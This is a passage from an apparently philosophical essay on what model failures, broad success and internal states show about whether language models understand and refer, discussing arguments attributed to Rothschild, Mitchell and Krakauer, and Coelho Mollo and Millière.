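Repeated failures are much weaker evidence about whether the network has an internal model of the subject. The network may contain the right information even when its answer doesn't reflect it, as with Laubrock's German texts. Such failures should lower confidence that the network represents the subject, but only examining its internal states can show whether it does. Failures are even weaker evidence about reference, because an answer can be wrong about Canberra only if it refers to Canberra.

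Wide success is better evidence of understanding in some senses than in others. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, argues that language models already reason across many subjects, and that there isn't enough text in the world for them to do so by copying. The mathematical results of 2026 strongly support that conclusion, at least for mathematics, and are excellent evidence of reliable performance there. A proof that passes a checker must also use its terms consistently throughout, though the same model might still misapply a term from poetry or law.

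Success also makes an internal model more likely, because a collection of separate shortcuts has to grow with every new kind of problem, while one good model of the subject can handle them all. But Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether an enormous system of correlations that could do everything human understanding does should still be called a set of shortcuts, or whether it would be a new, non-human form of understanding. A sceptic who thinks understanding requires compact causal models would deny that it was understanding, and no test score could refute this view.

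Reference is the hardest of the proposed criteria to test. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine two models with identical weights. One got them through pretraining and preference tuning, and the other through pretraining alone, by an extraordinary coincidence. On their account, the states that owe their reference to labellers' feedback would refer to the world in the first model but not in the second. Yet both models would give the same answers to every question, and a probe would find the same states in both.
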